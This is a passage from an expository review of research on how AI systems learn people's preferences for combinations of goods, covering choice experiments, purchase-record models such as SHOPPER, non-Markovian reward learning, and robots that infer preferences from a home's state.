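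Both parts of the model mattered. A version that used only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets, because it did not account for other explanations, such as the person having only one bag to choose from. A version that used only how surprising the choice was reached 0.74.

The researchers also compared the model with a weighted list of ten simple clues, such as how many sweets the person had turned down. When they fitted the weights on some cards and tested them on others, the clues had an average correlation of 0.77 for sweets, against 0.98 for the model on the same cards. The evidence for the model is weaker for shocks. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the students fell into several groups that seemed to sort the cards in different ways,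 and that simple clues fitted some groups better than the model did.

A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case where two plausible rules conflict. Lee picks a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel picks a bag with only X over two other bags of one sweet each. Lee has turned down more sweets, which suggests that he likes X more, but he may have wanted A. Both the model and the participants slightly favoured Rachel as the one who likes X more. In a third experiment, 30 people treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence than a single one. This makes sense if they assumed that choices are noisy, as most reward-learning systems do, because a repeat would add no information if people always chose what they liked best.

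These results show that adding up items' separate values can be a good model of how people interpret choices when they know nothing about the items. They don't show that people make the same assumption about goods they recognise. Jern and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for a Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player, and that some foods taste better together while others taste worse.

An observer who is interested in only one item can misjudge its value by ignoring how the others combine. Suppose someone chooses a box with a scarf, a disc and a player over a box with three unrelated items, and each item is again worth 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of 2. If the observer adds up separate values, the estimated chance that the scarf is worth 2 rises to 49%. But if the observer knows that the disc and player are worth an extra 5 together, the estimate stays at about 40%, because that pair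 is enough to explain the choice.

Jern and colleagues say that the model could easily use a utility function that allows for such interactions, and cite Gershman, Malmaud and Tenenbaum's *Structured Representations of Utility in Combinatorial Domains* (2017) as one source of such functions. They add that further experiments could test whether people's inferences about others match such a model. They consider Bergen and colleagues' study some evidence that people take interactions into account.

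An additive model can also be wrong about ordinary goods that have no special connection. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, people bid on single items and on bundles of them, and tended to bid less for a bundle than the sum of their bids for its items. Only one randomly selected bid counted, and participants had no chance to buy the items separately instead, so the lower bids can't be explained by the discounts shops often use to attract customers who could buy the items separately. An observer who added up people's bids for single items would therefore overestimate what they would pay for a bundle.

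### Working out combinations from their purpose

Bergen and colleagues' participants may have recognised complements by thinking about what the goods were for. People want wheels and a frame because they want a bicycle, and anyone who knows how a bicycle works knows it needs both. Bergen and colleagues say that the right utility function depends on the causal relations between the objects and on the person's goals.

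The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) presents a general version of this idea in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He starts from the problem that people care about far more than their actions ever show. For instance, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because he can infer this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI system could likewise infer some of a person's values from her other values, if it represented why she wants things as well as how much.

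His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value the person gets from some further outcome x, according to her own beliefs. Suppose that catching flu would cost Miriam 100 units of value and that a vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. If she has no other reason to want it, the vaccination is worth 12 to her. If she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

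The formula produces complements, although de Font-Reaulx doesn't discuss them. Suppose a working bicycle is worth 100 to someone, and wheels and frames are worth nothing for their own sake. If she already has a frame, getting a pair of wheels raises her chance of having a working bicycle from 0 to 100%, so the wheels are worth 100. If she has no prospect of getting a frame, they are worth 0, and if she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting one, they are worth 50. The formula also produces substitutes, such as vaccination and natural immunity, each of which makes the other less valuable.

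A learner that reasoned this way would not need a separate interaction term for every group of parts. If it had inferred that someone wants to take photographs, and that this requires a camera body, a lens and a battery, it could predict that they would want a battery after buying a body and a lens, even if it had never observed anyone buy a battery. An ordinary utility function can represent that the parts are valuable together, but not why. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning has this weakness. After observing Miriam get vaccinated, a system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but it could not infer that she wants to avoid flu.

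To infer which goods a customer wants together, a learner has to work out her purpose, because someone who runs a bicycle repair shop may want wheels without frames. Her beliefs also matter, because she may buy wheels that don't fit her frame, thinking they do. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should then help her get what she wants or what she would want if her beliefs were accurate.

Preferences that depend on taste, such as liking crisps with salsa, are harder to infer, because a learner who knows that someone wants to enjoy her food still doesn't know which foods she likes together.

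The formula also adds up the impacts on different outcomes, so it can miss combinations among goals. If someone values free time mainly when she is healthy enough to enjoy it, the value of a longer holiday depends on her health. The formula can capture this only if the designer adds an interaction term by listing "healthy and free" as a separate outcome. So reasoning from purpose greatly reduces the number of combinations of goods a learner has to discover, but the learner still needs some other way to find out which goals go together.

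### What would test the idea

De Font-Reaulx supports his proposal with everyday examples and neuroscience research on how the brain calculates value, but he reports no experiment. Bergen and colleagues' results fit the proposal, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Participants may know that some goods go together only because they have often seen them together, without thinking about what the goods are for.

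Bergen and colleagues suggest describing the causal relations between goods explicitly, so that participants' existing beliefs don't affect the answers. An experimenter could do this with two made-up machine parts. One group would read that John's machine needs both parts to run, a second would read that it runs on either part, and a third would be told nothing about the machine. All three groups would say whether John should take ten of one part or one of each. If people reason from what the parts are for, the first group should mostly choose one of each and the second should mostly choose ten of one part. If they rely on which things they have seen together, these two groups should give much the same answers, since nobody has seen the parts before.

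The experimenter could then change John's purpose. After watching him buy equal numbers of the two parts for weeks, participants would read that he has all the machines he needs and now only replaces one part, which wears out. Participants who reason from his purpose should immediately advise him to buy just that part. Those who only learned that the parts go together would keep recommending both until they saw him buy differently.

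A further condition could use pairs that John likes together for no stated reason, such as two colours, and measure how many of his choices participants need to see before they predict the next one correctly. If participants learned these pairs as quickly as the machine parts, knowing the purpose would not be helping them much.

The experimenter could measure what participants had inferred with a method from *Show or Tell?* (2020), which compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by explanation. The study used each learner's choices among coloured shapes to estimate how much weight the learner gave to pink things, to circles, and to pink circles in particular. The weight on pink circles is an interaction term, although it combines two features of one object rather than two separate goods. The method favoured small weights, so it would give pink circles a large weight of their own only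 if the learner's choices strongly supported one. Applied to the machine parts, the method would show whether participants had inferred that John valued the two parts jointly or only that he valued each part separately.

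## Evidence from purchase records

Shops record millions of purchases that people made with their own money, while experiments reach only a few hundred people and often use hypothetical choices. However, experimenters can offer exactly the choices that would distinguish one preference from another. Purchase records are harder to interpret because people buy things together for many reasons besides wanting them in combination.

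### Two explanations for the same basket

Suppose a shop's customers buy both wine and cheese on 34% of their trips, only wine on 16%, only cheese on 16% and neither on 34%. They buy cheese on 68% of the trips when they buy wine, compared with 32% of the trips when they don't. Perhaps cheese makes wine better. If all the customers are alike and follow noisy rationality with β at 0.5, these figures imply that the two are worth about $3 more together than apart.

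But the same figures would come from two kinds of customer with additive tastes, meaning that they don't care whether wine and cheese go together. Half the customers love rich food, and buy wine on 80% of trips and cheese on 80%, deciding on each separately. The other half buy each on 20% of trips, also deciding separately. The first group buys both on 64% of trips and the second on 4%, which averages to 34%, and the other three figures match too.

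Now the shop raises the price of cheese by $1.39. With β at 0.5, this halves a customer's odds of buying cheese, whether or not she buys wine.

| | Both | Only wine | Only cheese | Neither | Wine in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise, on either explanation | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| After it, two kinds of customer, additive tastes | 28% | 22% | 11% | 39% | 50% |
| After it, one kind of customer, complements | 23% | 21% | 11% | 45% | 44% |

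If tastes are additive, raising the price of cheese doesn't affect wine sales, and customers still buy wine on 50% of trips. If wine and cheese are complements, some customers who would have bought both now buy neither, and wine sales fall to 44% of trips. It would take about a thousand trips at each price to tell these apart reliably. Comparing trips when cheese is in stock with trips when it has run out would be a stronger test. Without cheese, wine sales would stay at 50% if tastes are additive but fall to 32% if the two are complements, so just over a hundred trips of each kind would be enough.

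Either test can mislead if the change in price or stock is related to demand for wine. A shop that discounts cheese every Christmas will sell more wine at the same time, whether or not the two are complements.

### Print and online newspapers

Gentzkow (2006) asked whether the free online edition of the *Washington Post* was a complement to the printed paper or a substitute. His working paper, *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, became a 2007 journal article. He used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area, conducted between March 2000 and February 2003. It recorded what people had read in the previous 24 hours and the previous five weekdays, rather than what they had bought. Manzini and colleagues used readership figures from this study to compare their criteria. Those figures imply that 76% of online readers also read the printed paper, compared with 55% of everyone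 else.

In Gentzkow's model, the utility of reading several papers is the sum of their separate utilities, plus an interaction term for the combination and a random shock. How much someone likes a paper depends on recorded traits, such as age, education and politics, and on lasting personal tastes that the survey didn't record. These tastes can be correlated across papers, so the model can represent news enthusiasts who like every paper.

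Data from a single day can't separate the interaction term from the correlation in tastes. How often people read each edition determines its average utility, which leaves one number, how often they read both, to determine two unknowns. Gentzkow shows that in earlier models the answer came from the assumptions, not the data. If people often read both editions, one type of model would imply that the editions were substitutes, another that they were independent and a third that they were complements.

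He therefore needed something that made online reading easier without affecting how much people enjoyed print. He used internet access at work, use of the internet for work or study, and a fast connection at home. These act like a price cut for the online edition, which was free throughout. If the editions are complements, people with internet access at work should read more print, other things being equal. If the editions merely appeal to the same people, access should make no difference to print reading, and if they are substitutes, it should reduce it.

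The survey's two time periods also helped distinguish complements from substitutes. Someone for whom the editions are complements will tend to read both on some days and neither on others. A news enthusiast who treats them as substitutes will also read both editions frequently, but more often on different days.

The estimated relationship changed sign as Gentzkow allowed for more differences among readers:

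| Differences among readers in the model | Estimated effect of the online edition on print profits |
|---|---|
| None | +$11 million a year |
| Recorded traits | +$5 million a year |
| Recorded traits and unrecorded tastes | −$5.5 million a year |

In the full model, the two editions are weak substitutes. The online edition reduced the printed paper's readership by about 27,000 a day, or 1.5%. If the online edition disappeared, nearly 80% of the people who read both would read print alone, and 27% of those who read only online would switch to print. A learner that had many facts about each reader but made no allowance for unrecorded tastes would have wrongly classed the editions as complements.

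The estimates could be biased if people who love reading the news are also more likely to have office jobs with internet access. When Gentzkow added detailed controls for occupation and industry to a simpler version of the analysis, the editions looked like slightly stronger substitutes. Leaving home broadband out of the full model changed little. He warns that his results depend more on the assumed formulas than they would if the data included price changes or a complete daily diary. The dollar figures also assume that the *Post* set its print price to maximise profit. Apart from random shocks, the interaction term is the same for every reader, so the model is of little help in finding the individuals who enjoy one edition more because they have read the other.

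Gentzkow also discusses goods that the survey missed. Suppose watching CNN makes people want the printed paper more and the online one less. Viewers will read print, and few people will read both. The model will classify the two editions as substitutes even if reading one has no direct effect on the value of the other. Gentzkow points out that this classification is right for predicting the effect of a higher print price, as long as CNN stays on the air. It would be wrong for an assistant trying to infer whether reading one edition makes the other less valuable.

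### A model of a supermarket trip

Gentzkow's model covers three newspapers. *SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) models whole baskets from a supermarket with thousands of products. It estimates the interactions between products from receipts, without labels showing which ones belong together.

The model treats a shopping trip as a series of choices. The customer puts an item in her basket, looks again at everything left in the shop, and repeats this until her best option is to pay, which the model counts as one more item. Each choice follows noisy rationality. Receipts don't show the order in which she chose the items, so in principle the model adds up the probabilities of all possible orders. In practice, the program samples one or a few orders at a time.

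Before any thinking ahead, the utility of adding item c is

u(c) = base(c) + ρ_c · (average of α over the items already in the basket)

The base part depends on the item's popularity, this customer's tastes, the price and the week of the year. Her tastes account for items she buys together simply because she likes both. The rest of the formula is the interaction. Each item has two lists of numbers, α and ρ, each with 100 entries for the supermarket data. Roughly, α describes the item itself and ρ describes the kind of basket it suits. The dot means the model multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results.

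If each list had only two numbers, taco shells might have α = (1, 0), hot dogs α = (0, 1) and taco seasoning ρ = (2, −1). If the basket contains only taco shells, the utility of seasoning rises by 2, which multiplies its odds of being chosen over an unaffected item by about 7. If the basket contains only hot dogs, the utility falls by 1. If it contains both, the average of the two α lists is (0.5, 0.5), so the utility rises by 0.5. The program finds all these numbers by fitting them to the receipts.

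The lists greatly reduce what the program has to learn. The 5,590 products in Ruiz and colleagues' data form 15.6 million pairs, but two lists of 100 numbers per product contain only 1.1 million numbers. The lists also let the program generalise. If two brands of taco shells have similar lists, it can estimate how well the less popular brand goes with seasoning even if nobody has bought the two together.

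The model used by Ruiz and colleagues can represent only interactions between pairs of items. They note that it can handle three complementary items only if the items are also complementary in pairs. It therefore can't represent a camera body, lens and battery that are useless until all three are present.

So far, the model's customer chooses each item without considering what she might buy next, which causes trouble with complements. If taco shells are expensive today, she should be less interested in seasoning, but the formula doesn't link the two until one of them is in her basket. Ruiz and colleagues address this with "thinking ahead", which adds to each item's utility the utility of the best item she could choose next. Expensive shells then make seasoning less attractive because they lower the utility of the next choice. Ruiz and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning,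 which also explains an action partly by what it makes possible later. Their customer looks only one step ahead, so she could still start buying a set of three items without noticing that the last one is too expensive.

### Simulated shoppers and real receipts

Ruiz and colleagues first tried the model on an artificial shop with eight products, 100 customers and 1,000 trips per customer. Half the customers were new parents, who often bought coffee and nappies, and half were students, who often bought instant noodles and sweets. Customers decided on each of these four products separately, based on its price. Every customer also bought either hot dogs with buns or taco shells with seasoning, and never just one item from a pair. The shop marked up prices at random. A program that looked only at co-purchases might have mistaken coffee and nappies for complements.

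In one example, a new parent is choosing her first item when taco shells are expensive. The version of the model without thinking ahead gives taco seasoning a 17% chance, about the same as hot dogs or buns. The version with thinking ahead gives seasoning 6%, and hot dogs and buns 24% each. Both versions correctly give noodles and sweets almost no chance. When the researchers changed the price pattern and simulated new trips, the version with thinking ahead gave the purchases made on those trips about 1.7 times the probability, on average.

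The real data came from a large grocery store and covered 570,878 baskets, nearly 6 million purchases and 3,206 customers over 97 weeks. To compare models, the researchers grouped the products into 374 categories and held back the last two months. Each model predicted one item in a basket from the others. The table shows their scores as the typical probability that a model gave to the item the customer bought. Guessing at random would give 0.27%.

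| Purchases | Best earlier model | SHOPPER without prices or seasons | Full SHOPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73% | 0.87% | 0.89% |
| Price more than 15% from the month's average | 0.63% | 0.81% | 0.97% |

The earlier models had no information about prices, so comparing the two versions of SHOPPER is more useful. Including prices and seasons raised the typical probability by only 2% over all purchases, but by 20% when prices were unusual. This suggests that the model learned something real about how customers respond to prices. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's would be, because the store chose when to change its prices. Ruiz and colleagues controlled for the week of the year to account for cases such as Halloween, when demand for sweets rises and the store may also discount them. Those controls can't account for one-off events, such as a local festival.

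On the real receipts, including thinking ahead in the model raised the probability it assigned to the actual purchases by only about 5% per item. In the artificial shop, every customer bought one of two inseparable pairs on every trip. Few groceries are useless apart, so supermarket purchases are a fairly undemanding test of whether a model can learn strict combinations.

When the researchers fitted the model to individual products, it gave high complementarity scores to plausible pairs, such as tortillas with taco seasoning (2.40) and hot dog buns with frankfurters (2.99). No price experiment confirmed these pairs. To save computing time, this version of the model did not account for shoppers thinking ahead.

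The model averages interactions over the items in the basket, so even strong ones have less effect when the basket is large. When the basket contains only frankfurters, a score of 2.99 multiplies the odds of buns by about 20. If it also contains nine items unrelated to buns, the same score multiplies the odds by 1.35. The average receipt in these data had about ten items. It is hard to believe that picking up milk and soap makes people want buns for their frankfurters so much less. Ruiz and colleagues accept that averaging suits some settings better than others.

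Substitutes are harder to find in receipts, because customers rarely buy most pairs of products together, whether they are substitutes or unrelated. Ruiz and colleagues therefore looked for products with similar effects on what else customers buy. Two brands of taco shells, for example, both make customers more likely to buy salsa and beans. But hot dogs and buns, which are complements, also have similar effects on purchases of products such as ketchup, so the method has to exclude pairs with high complementarity scores.

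The prediction scores are now mainly of historical interest, and a newer model would probably beat them. But better prediction alone would not show which explanation of the wine and cheese purchases is right, because both predict exactly the same baskets until the price changes.

### Corrections for a few combinations

A model can start with additive utilities and correct only the combinations that need it, instead of giving every pair an interaction. *An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection* (2023) describes most models of how people choose sets of items as "additive with corrections". Fishburn and LaValle (1996) gave each pair a correction. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) allowed corrections of any kind, but only for a limited number of sets. A model like theirs could correct the utility of a camera body, lens and battery together without correcting that of any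 pair.

This kind of model can also roughly measure how common strong interactions are. The 374 grocery categories form 69,751 pairs. If 500 corrections predicted baskets almost as well as a correction for every pair, we could conclude that most pairs hardly interact in these records, at least among categories that customers buy often enough to judge.

People may often want things in combination even if purchase records need few corrections, because manufacturers and shops have already assembled the combinations that people want most reliably. A bicycle or a pair of shoes is one line on a receipt, so neither needs a correction. The remaining corrections have the same two explanations as the wine and cheese. They show that customers choose a set more or less often than their separate choices would predict, which may only mean that some customers like everything in it.

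### When the shop suggests the second item

Online shops that suggest items to go with a customer's choices may not need to know why people buy two things together. Recommending nappies to people who buy baby formula can increase sales even if the only link is that parents buy both. Ruiz and colleagues use these products as an example of goods that people often buy together but that are not complements, since people don't want fewer nappies when a shop runs out of formula. An assistant that orders for someone does need to know whether products are complements. If formula is out of stock, it should still order the nappies, but if taco shells are out of stock, it should probably leave out the taco seasoning.

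Recommendations also affect the records that later programs learn from. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, point out that the options a customer sees often reflect her preferences, for instance because an online retailer's recommender system selected them. Suppose a website suggests cheese to everyone who has put wine in the basket and to nobody else. If 30% of the people who see the suggestion buy cheese, and 10% of the others buy it without the suggestion, wine buyers will seem three times as keen on cheese, even if wine has no effect on how much anyone wants it.

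The shop could learn more by recommending cheese to a random half of its customers and checking whether that half also buys more wine. The recommendation would serve the same purpose as internet access at work in Gentzkow's study, with the advantage that random assignment can't depend on customers' tastes.

### What is already at home

Some of the strictest complements rarely appear on the same receipt. Someone who buys a razor handle every five years and blades every month will buy them together in at most one of every 60 blade purchases. SHOPPER uses only the contents of the current basket, so it would find almost no connection between them. The handle the customer already owns is an example of the hidden context that makes a customer's choices look like noise. A loyalty card would help by linking purchases over time, but it wouldn't record a handle that was a present or came from another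 shop.

Even a complete purchase history would not show why someone bought something or who it was for. A family may buy two brands of cereal every week because one child refuses to eat the first and another refuses to eat the second. The brands look like complements on the receipts, and in a sense they are for the household, which needs both to feed everyone. But neither child wants the two together, so an assistant that served each of them a mixture would satisfy neither. Purchase records can also hide how many people use a product. Gentzkow compared the survey with circulation figures and inferred that about 2.4 adults read each copy of the *Post*, unless people exaggerated their reading, but a newsagent's till would have recorded one customer per copy. A single basket can also serve several unrelated purposes. Ruiz and colleagues mention school lunches, a dinner party and pet care, and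 suggest that separating such needs would sharpen their estimates.

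## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

In a simulation, researchers set the preferences themselves, so they can compare them with what the learner infers. They can't check this directly with supermarket receipts, because nobody knows the true preferences behind them. Researchers can also use simulations to study actions that unfold over time, where the value of a combination may depend on order as well as contents. For example, a key is useful only if the agent picks it up before reaching the chest it opens.

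### Three steps to a chest

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a reward at each step and adds these rewards up. Researchers call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. The total of such rewards is additive over steps, just as the simplest model of the shoe shop was additive over shoes.

Suppose a corridor has a key at one end, a chest at the other and one square of path between them. A journey lasts three steps and is worth 10 if the agent reaches the chest with the key, and 0 otherwise. A learner that observes only the agent's position has to give the key's square one value and the chest's square another, with the path counting as 0. The squared error is smallest when the key and the chest are each worth 2. The table gives four journeys and their totals under these values.

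| Journey | True worth | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Key, path, chest | 10 | 4 |
| Chest, path, key | 0 | 4 |
| Key, path, path | 0 | 2 |
| Chest, path, path | 0 | 2 |

No values could fit the first two journeys, because they contain the same squares. An agent that maximised the learner's total might stand at the chest for all three steps, scoring 6, and never fetch the key.

An interaction term for visiting both squares would not help either, since both of those journeys visit both. The learner needs a record, h, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent picks up the key. Then

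reward = 10·(1 if at the chest, else 0)·h

is correct for all four journeys, and the total is still a plain sum over steps. So adding up rewards doesn't in itself rule out combinations. The trouble starts when the state leaves out something the preference depends on. If the state listed everything the agent had collected, the reward at the last step could be any utility function of that bundle.

### Learning what to remember

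A designer who knows about the key can add h by hand. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether a neural network could work out such a record from nothing but the total score of each journey. Their model is

total = Σ R(s, a, h), with h updated at every step by a rule δ(h, s, a)

where s is the state and a the action. The network has to learn the reward rule R and the update rule δ together.

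Four of their five tasks take place on a square with a treasure zone, where the agent has 100 steps and the state contains only its position. In the Key task, each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone, and 0 otherwise. In the Charger task, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge. Ignoring travel time, an agent that charges for n steps and spends the rest in the treasure zone receives a total reward of 0.02·n·(100 − n), for n up to 50. The best plan divides the time equally, for a total reward of 50. Charging and treasure therefore combine rather like the beach days and cruise days of the Cobb–Douglas holiday, while the key and the treasure are closer to a pair of shoes. In the other two tasks on the square, the treasure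 changes with time. In the fifth task, a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

For each task on the square, the researchers generated 5,000 journeys by random movement, and a program labelled each with its exact total. They compared one network that had no memory with three that carried two numbers from each step to the next, using a standard design called long short-term memory. The table shows the average squared error of the networks' predicted totals on new journeys in the Key task.

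| Network | How it predicts the total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Scores each step separately and adds up the scores | 7.76 |
| Memory, total only | Processes the whole journey, then predicts the total from the final memory | 0.36 |
| Memory, step by step | Predicts each step's reward from the memory and adds up the rewards | 0.49 |
| Memory and current step | Does the same, but also uses the current step directly | 0.39 |

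Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 2.8 points without memory and about 0.6 with it. The researchers plotted the two numbers stored in the last network's memory and found that moments before and after the agent got the key fell into separate regions, although no label had referred to a key. They also trained new agents on the learned rewards and memories. Across the tasks, agents that used the last network came closest in performance to agents that had the true reward and the true record. Agents that had the true reward but knew only their position did badly, so an agent needs the memory to act on a combination as well as to learn it.

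The network learned the combination here, but the researchers helped it considerably. They knew that two numbers would be enough. They also used their knowledge of the key to balance the data, discarding surplus journeys until a quarter had no key, a quarter had the key but no treasure, and half had both in the right order. Such a balanced sample would be hard to collect by observing real people, because people who know that a chest is locked rarely walk up to it without the key.

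Early and colleagues tested imperfect labels by swapping some of them between journeys. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the last network did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels. The spacecraft task was harder, and many of the networks got stuck during training. The reported results cover only the best five of ten. The method also assumes that the hidden record affects the reward but not what happens next, so it would not suit a task where a key opened a door along the way.

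These networks are tiny by current standards. A modern one should easily remember a key, but it would still need journeys that show what the key is worth without the treasure.

### Learning the order of steps

Most people fold in both sleeves of a shirt before they fold it in half, but few would think to mention the order. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) proposes a way to learn such sequences from demonstrations.

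Their method looks for a ranking of states in which later moments of a good demonstration come higher than earlier ones. It then scores any plan by

τ = (pairs of moments in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A three-stage task scores 1 if the agent completes the stages in order, 1/3 if it swaps the last two, and −1 if it reverses all three. The credit for each stage depends on what came before it, so no fixed reward per state could replace the score.

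Fixed rewards can also fail to carry over when the environment changes. In an example that Xie and colleagues take from earlier work, an agent should reach a goal without first entering a bad state, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. If the agent has a 10% chance of slipping into a bad state, the penalty there has to exceed 0.16 to produce the right behaviour, and if the chance is 30%, it has to exceed 0.48. The researchers trained two learners at 10% and tested them at 30%. The one that used order still behaved correctly, while maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning chose the wrong route. The two differed little when the chance in the test was below 24%.

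A second experiment used an invented ritual in which a chief takes all five torches from the first stage, one or three pieces of bamboo from the second, and four pieces of clay from the third. In the test, there were six of each object and the agent could visit the stages in any order. Both learners worked out the right quantities, including "all the torches", but only the order-based one kept to the order, with a τ of 0.96. The researchers had supplied a small language with words for "all", "some" and "how many", and the learners had to find which rules in it fitted. A rule that uses "all" and is learned from five torches also covers six, whereas a list of interaction terms for five particular torches would not cover the sixth.

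In the folding experiment, the researchers collected 15 good folds from human demonstrators in a realistic simulator, and the agent folded clothes with different outlines. It learned the folding order and the relevant features of the cloth from people. The researchers built in a grammar for describing shapes and a model of what each fold does. They show pictures of the folded clothes but report no success rate.

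Learning the right order is also not quite the same as learning a combination. The ranking places a folded shirt above a half-folded one but doesn't show how much better it is. An agent with time for only half the folds would need to know whether they are worth making.

### What people judge in a short clip

Researchers often collect a person's judgement of behaviour by showing her two short clips and asking which is better. They usually model her answer as noisily rational, with the utility of a clip equal to the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this model describes people's judgements poorly.

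The corridor shows why the assumption matters for combinations. Suppose the agent starts on the path and earns a reward of 10 if it reaches the chest carrying the key within three steps. In one clip it spends the first step fetching the key, and in the other it stands still. Neither clip contains any reward, so the summed-reward model predicts people will be indifferent, but most people would prefer the first. To explain their preference, a learner that uses this model has to give the key a reward of its own, even if the state records whether the agent has it, and so makes the same mistake as the shoe shop by giving one item part of the value of the pair.

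Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most the agent could still earn from a given point. Fetching the key has a regret of 10 − (0 + 10) = 0, because the agent can still reach the chest in time. Standing still has a regret of 10 − (0 + 0) = 10. The regret model therefore predicts the preference without giving the key any value of its own.

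To compare the two models, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The destination pays $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks change the total by a dollar or two. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The regret model gave a typical probability of 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best route, and the game was designed to make that route hard to find. The regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than summed reward when there were few judgements to learn from, and both models always did when there were many.

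The experiment is good evidence that people judge a clip partly by where the agent ends up. It doesn't show that a learner can recover combinations from such judgements, because the game had no combinations to recover. Even the coins stayed on the road after the van drove over them, so no reward depended on what the van had already done.

### An answer to "frame or wheels?"

The judges in the delivery game could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers excluded those answers. Someone who has to choose between a bicycle's frame and its wheels might well give that answer, and it seems worth keeping.

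Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat it as information. Their judge can prefer either option, call them equal, or call them incomparable. The model assumes that she has several objectives, such as speed and safety, and gives each label a score based on how far the options differ on each objective:

- first option better: half the sum of the differences
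- second option better: minus half that sum
- equal: a constant α
- incomparable: γ times the spread of the differences, plus a constant β

The probability of each label is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two objectives, the spread is the gap between the two differences, divided by √2. When α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the judge prefers a route that is better by 4 on both speed and safety 94% of the time. If the route is better by 4 on speed but worse by 4 on safety, she calls the two routes incomparable 78% of the time.

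The model handles the bicycle less well. To someone who values only complete bicycles, a frame alone and wheels alone are equally useless, so all the differences are 0. The most likely label is then "equal", at 48%, while "incomparable" has a probability of only 17%. If that person kept answering "incomparable", the learner would have to attribute this to a conflict between objectives, such as wanting frames and wanting wheels. For most of their results, Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features, added up over the steps. With features that count frames and wheels separately, the learner would value ten frames ten times as much as one.

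They acknowledge that options can also seem incomparable because the question is ambiguous or leaves something out, but they set this case aside to study conflicts. The question "Frame or wheels?" is ambiguous in this way because the answer depends on what the person already owns.

The paper is mainly theoretical and proves that even unlimited labels don't fully determine the objectives. With two objectives, a learner can't tell which is which, or exactly how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can produce the same labels. The model doesn't learn complements or have them built in, unless a designer adds a feature such as "complete bicycles". The label could still prompt a better question, such as whether she would rather have a frame with wheels or two frames.

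### What a home reveals

A robot that arrives in a home has seen none of the choices that made it look as it does, but it can see the result. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer preferences from a single snapshot. For each reward it considers, their robot works out how a noisily rational person, Alice, might have acted beforehand. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state:

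P(snapshot | reward) = Σ P(past and snapshot | reward), summed over possible pasts

It then adjusts the reward to make the snapshot as probable as it can, while favouring smaller weights. If a vase stands unbroken in a room where many routes would have knocked it over, rewards that penalise broken vases make the snapshot more probable. Jeon and colleagues suggest skipping the simulation of the past and treating the snapshot itself as Alice's choice from all the states the home could have been in.

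The method is promising for learning unstated preferences because Alice doesn't have to say anything or even be there. In one simulation, a robot with no instructions saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and continued the harvest.

Another simulation combines a toy train with batteries. The train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. There were two batteries at first, and in the snapshot one is gone and the train is running. The robot infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would explain why she used one up. Its only instruction is to go to a purple door, yet it correctly fetches the remaining battery and keeps the train running.

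The robot acts correctly even though its learned reward is partly wrong. Alice values a battery because it powers the train, but the robot's reward would assign some value to getting rid of batteries even if the train were beyond repair. The robot can represent the useful combination only because the researchers gave it a feature for whether the train is running. Its reward is a weighted sum of hand-written features, so it learns the weights but not which things work together. For example, it could learn that Alice wants shoes in pairs only if a designer gave it a count of complete pairs.

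A snapshot also reveals little about choices that Alice had no reason to make. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from her route, the room would have looked the same whether or not she cared about breaking it. The robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase and walked through it.

Alice was simulated, and the robot had an exact model of its small world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for hand-written features by training networks to describe states and to simulate actions backwards. The algorithm could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. The learned features might include combinations that no designer had thought of, but reproducing a physical skill doesn't test for this.

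### Which things share a shelf

*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) describes a robot that tidies shelves according to people's preferences. Real people rated how well pairs of objects go together on a shelf. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, predicts a person's missing ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The robot then groups the objects to satisfy the predicted ratings as well as it can.

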